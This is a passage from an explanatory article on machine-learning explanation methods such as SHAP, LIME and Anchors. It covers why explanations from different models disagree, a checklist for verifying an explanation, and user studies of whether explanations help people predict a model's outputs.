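|---|---|
| Two kinds of boosted trees | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Boosted trees and random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Any tree model and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

The two models' top three features, the ones a reader would notice, were not the same in 77% of comparisons. On the income data, the boosted trees' main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two explanations of the same prediction.

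Most of this probably comes from real differences between the models. They agreed on the cases in the comparison, but SHAP scores also depend on a model's outputs for other inputs, and the five models disagreed on almost a third of the test cases. Even models that agree on all real data can have different SHAP scores. Suppose a second model applies the example rule with x4, the exact copy of x1, in place of x1. It makes the same decision for every real applicant, but SHAP with background data gives x4 the score that x1 had in the first model. Both explanations are correct because the models use different features. If the bank corrects an error in x1 and forgets to update x4, only the first model's output can change.

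Part of the gap between trees and logistic regression may come from the explanation tools. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling-based version of SHAP for logistic regression. The two methods can fill in unknown features differently, and some setups explain log-odds while others explain probabilities. With LIME, which treats all models the same way, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 on five datasets, compared with 0.26 for SHAP on all 24. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, which is also plausible.

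A follow-up experiment was meant to isolate the type of model as the cause. On identical training data, boosted trees with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while boosted trees and logistic regression averaged 0.369. But this boosted-tree software makes no random choices during training by default, so the different seeds probably produced the same model. The correlation of about 0.7 between different kinds of boosted trees is a better guide to how closely similar models agree.

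Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations for each case and not treating any single explanation as definitive if the average is below 0.5. That makes sense for someone who wants to learn what drives income or reoffending in the world, since equally good models lead to different answers. It makes less sense for an applicant who wants to know why a particular model refused them a loan. The applicant should get the explanation of the model the bank used, because other models' explanations have no bearing on its decision.

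### A checklist

The order below puts cheap checks first, and any of the early ones can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Confirm that the explanation comes from the model that made the decision, in the same version and with any business rules included. Run the model on the instance and make sure the output matches.
2. Write the explanation as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "these values guarantee a refusal" or "raising x2 to 0.6 would change the outcome". For a list of scores, write down what the reader is likely to conclude from it.
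3. If the claim is about a change, make the change and run the model.
4. If the claim is about scores, check how well they reproduce the model's outputs on fresh samples, and rerun the tool with another random seed.
5. If the claim is about sufficiency, look for exceptions among real cases first. Any that turn up are certainly possible. Then keep the listed values fixed, vary all the others at random and count how often the prediction changes.
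6. If a guarantee is necessary and the model can be written as constraints, ask a solver for an exception.
7. Decide whether the exception could really occur. If it couldn't, add the fact that excludes it as a constraint, search again, and state that fact alongside the explanation.
8. If possible exceptions remain, either repair the rule or report its precision, together with how often the model gives the same prediction without the rule.
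9. Remove any features that the final rule doesn't need.

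## Testing whether people can predict the model from an explanation

An explanation can pass every check in the previous section and still mislead its reader. The loan applicant in the first section got a true reason for the refusal, but appealed over x1 alone and lost. Checking the explanation against the model can't detect that mistake, because it comes from how the applicant read the explanation.

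Researchers look for such mistakes by showing people explanations and then asking them to predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. (Some studies use the second name for a harder task, in which people must alter the input themselves to get a different output.)

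Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't test whether they can predict the model from it. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), people found a medical risk model's output easier to interpret in a simplified form, such as a list of factors with percentages, than as raw rules. But percentages leave out the thresholds, which a reader needs to work out the result for another patient. Better decisions don't prove that people understand the model either, since they can improve by copying a model that is usually right.

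Even a correct explanation may not help people predict. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with one stretch highlighted and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The answer depended on whether that stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. When the highlight was in exactly the right place, average accuracy was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people in this group did very well, but others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could name the pattern afterwards. When the highlight overlapped the right stretch by only 70%, average accuracy fell to 54%.

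### The Anchors study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student browsed ten of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for ten new cases. The student then saw one explanation and predicted ten more cases, then saw a second explanation and predicted another ten. Each student saw LIME explanations on either the income data or the reoffending data, and Anchors on the other. For each of two pictures, the students also predicted how an image system would answer 20 questions about it, before and after seeing explanations.

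Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know". Precision is the share of predictions that were correct, leaving out the "I don't know" answers. Each cell below lists the results for no explanation, LIME and Anchors, in that order.

| Task | Precision, % | Cases answered, % | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 55 / 68 / 100 | 80 / 89 / 43 | 30 / 29 / 13 |
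| Income, two explanations | – / 90 / 87 | – / 79 / 62 | – / 38 / 11 |
| Reoffending, one explanation | 83 / 98 / 98 | 64 / 55 / 25 | 36 / 25 / 14 |
| Reoffending, two explanations | – / 73 / 96 | – / 63 / 45 | – / 24 / 19 |
| Picture 1 | 62 / 58 / 93 | 40 / 72 / 32 | 19 / 9 / 5 |
| Picture 2 | 68 / 76 / 99 | 31 / 54 / 27 | 14 / 11 / 4 |

Students were faster with Anchors in every row, and their precision was much higher in four of the six, but they answered fewer cases. Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives roughly the share of all cases predicted correctly. On that measure LIME is ahead in every row, for example by 61% to 43% with one explanation on the income data. So Anchors suits a reader who needs to avoid confident mistakes, and LIME may suit one who has to make a prediction for every case.

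The study was small, with about 13 students per explanation type on each dataset. All the students made predictions without explanations first, so practice could account for some of their improvement once they had explanations, but not for the difference between LIME and Anchors. The students also knew what a model and a prediction were, which many loan applicants don't. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with it. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with Anchors.

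### When readers have to answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) made the test stricter. People had to predict the model's output for every case, and the model had been right on exactly half of the cases, so nobody could succeed by guessing the true answer. Each person made predictions before and after seeing explanations of the same examples, and the explanations never covered the test inputs.

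The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 responses. The models were neural networks, one for income data and one for film reviews. Besides LIME and Anchors, the study tested prototypes (similar known cases, which require a specially built model), step-by-step paths to a counterfactual, and a combination of all four. Without explanations, participants averaged 71% accuracy on the income data and 63% on the reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with its 95% margin of error. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

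| Explanation | Income | Reviews | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Counterfactual paths | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

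Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on the income data and prototypes on altered inputs. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to look significant by chance, so even these two are weak evidence. The margins of error are also too wide to rule out useful improvements from most of the other methods.

The two studies' results for Anchors are compatible. Suppose a rule covers 10% of the test cases and is always right on them. A reader who can decline to answer the rest has a precision of 100%, but one who has to guess them is right only 55% of the time. In an example from Hase and Bansal, the model classified a review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help people predict the new classification, which was negative. Only 7 of 13 people got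 it right after seeing an explanation, and none of the methods improved on the result without explanations.

People also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the output. On the income data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, so ratings gave little indication of which explanations had helped. The combination was among the highest rated.

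### Naming the reason without predicting the output

Showing people a system's rules can teach them which feature mattered without teaching them to predict what the system will do next. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and to learn when a simulated adviser recommends more or less insulin. The adviser followed six fixed rules, such as recommending a higher dose when the temperature is above 26 °C. One group saw the relevant rule with each piece of advice, another saw two past cases from either side of the threshold, and a third saw no explanation. After 18 examples, everyone faced 30 new situations.

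The group that had seen rules was clearly better at naming the factor behind the advice, and the type of explanation accounted for 41% of the variance in this score. But the groups did not differ significantly in predicting the advice itself (p = 0.264). The paper reports the same effect size for both results, which must be a mistake. In groups of this size, a p-value of 0.264 corresponds to about 6% of the variance. With 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The situations may also have been too intuitive to reveal a difference, because people with no explanation already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time.

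The rule group rated its understanding of the system higher than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, however, the correlation between these ratings and correct predictions was −0.007.

In a second experiment, with 45 other people, the adviser was wrong a third of the time. Both kinds of explanation led people to follow its advice more often, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.192). An explanation that describes the system correctly can still do harm if it makes people follow advice more often without helping them notice errors.

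### Scores, rules and counterfactuals since 2025

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared rules and weights with 340 people. The rules came from a small decision tree and the weights from a linear model, each imitating a neural network and matching it on 90% of the test cases. (Both described the network as a whole, not a single prediction.) The significant differences were:

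| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: predict, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine: predict, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine: change one feature to get the other output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data were less linear than the wine data and had a slightly smaller tree. The rules were also harder to remember than the weights. Hiding the tree lowered people's accuracy by 15 points on mushrooms and 11 on wine, while hiding the weights made little difference.

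On the third task, people who had seen rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past the thresholds they remembered. But those thresholds came from the tree, and the network's boundaries could be elsewhere. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and never took part, so the results leave out almost half of those who tried.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested SHAP scores, single counterfactuals and counterfactuals given as ranges on 236 people, using a random forest that estimates Dutch house prices. None of the groups given explanations predicted the forest's estimate for a new house significantly better than the group without them. The paper still concludes that ranges improve understanding, because people who saw them estimated a house's true price more accurately, by about 0.16 standard deviations. But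 these people could see the forest's estimate during that task, so they may have just relied on it more. They also chose to let the AI decide more often in a later task. The three explanation types did not differ significantly.

The choice of questions can also determine which explanation scores best. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 438 people understood a loan model when each saw one of six displays. LIME scored highest, at 41.2, and Anchors lowest, at 23.0. But two of the three questions asked which feature had the most predictive power and which features pushed towards the decision. LIME's chart shows both directly, while an anchor isn't meant to rank features. The third question asked for the model's decision on the case in the display, so none of the questions tested whether people could predict the model's decisions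 on new cases.

These three studies recruited online workers. Evidence from professionals is mostly opinion. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, asked experts for their views but did not ask them to predict outputs. Some called SHAP plots "uninformative", and two thought the plots could mislead. One expert said that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

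No study seems to have tested whether formally proved explanations help people predict a model, either. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the guarantees as correctness and irredundancy, which are properties of the rule rather than of how people use it. The closest evidence is the insulin study, where the rules were exact because the researchers had written the system themselves, yet reading them did not clearly improve people's predictions.

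### A small test to copy

Baer and colleagues' design is easy to reuse. People get 20 practice cases with feedback and then 20 test cases without it, and the whole session took a median of 12 minutes. A version for checking one kind of explanation could work like this:

1. Recruit people who resemble the eventual readers. Give half of them the explanations, and give the other half the same examples and outputs without explanations.
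2. Pick test cases that neither group has seen. Balance them by output, and by whether the model was right.
3. Let people answer "can't tell", then ask for their best guess anyway. This measures both confident errors, as in the Anchors study, and overall accuracy, as in Hase and Bansal's.
4. Keep the explanation visible only if real readers will have it in front of them when they use it.

Randomly chosen cases may miss the mistakes that matter, so some should lie near thresholds and some outside the rule's coverage. For example, suppose the explanation for (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) is "if x2 < 0.6, the output is 0":

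| Test case | Model's output | Answer the rule supports | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.55, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | applying the rule near its threshold |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | whether readers think changing x1 is enough |
| (0.3, 0.65, 0.9) | 1 | can't tell | whether readers stop where the rule stops |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0.4) | 0 | can't tell | whether readers think raising x2 is enough |

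The last two cases are useful as a pair because a reader who misreads the rule as "the output is 0 only if x2 < 0.6" will answer 1 to both, and will be right about the first by luck. A test with only cases like the first would score this reader as correct.

A small test can't rank methods, but it can expose a common misreading. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. With ten people per group and a standard deviation in accuracy of about 20 points between people, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points. But if eight out of ten readers confidently give the same wrong answer, we can be 95% confident that at least 44% of similar readers would do the same.

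There is no agreed pass mark, so it's best to set one before collecting answers. Baer and colleagues treated a loss of 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 cases, as large enough to matter. I would withdraw an explanation if readers' confident predictions were less accurate with it than without it. LIME's result on the first picture is a warning of this kind, since students answered 72% of the questions instead of 40%, but their precision fell from 62% to 58%. I would also withdraw an explanation if readers shared a misreading of something people will act on, such as what to change before reapplying for a loan, even if average accuracy was good.

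If people don't predict the model more accurately but follow it more often, the explanation is only persuading them. Sometimes rewording the explanation fixes this, for example by adding "raising x2 may not be enough, because x1 also failed". The new version needs to be tested on new readers, because the first group has already learned from the test.
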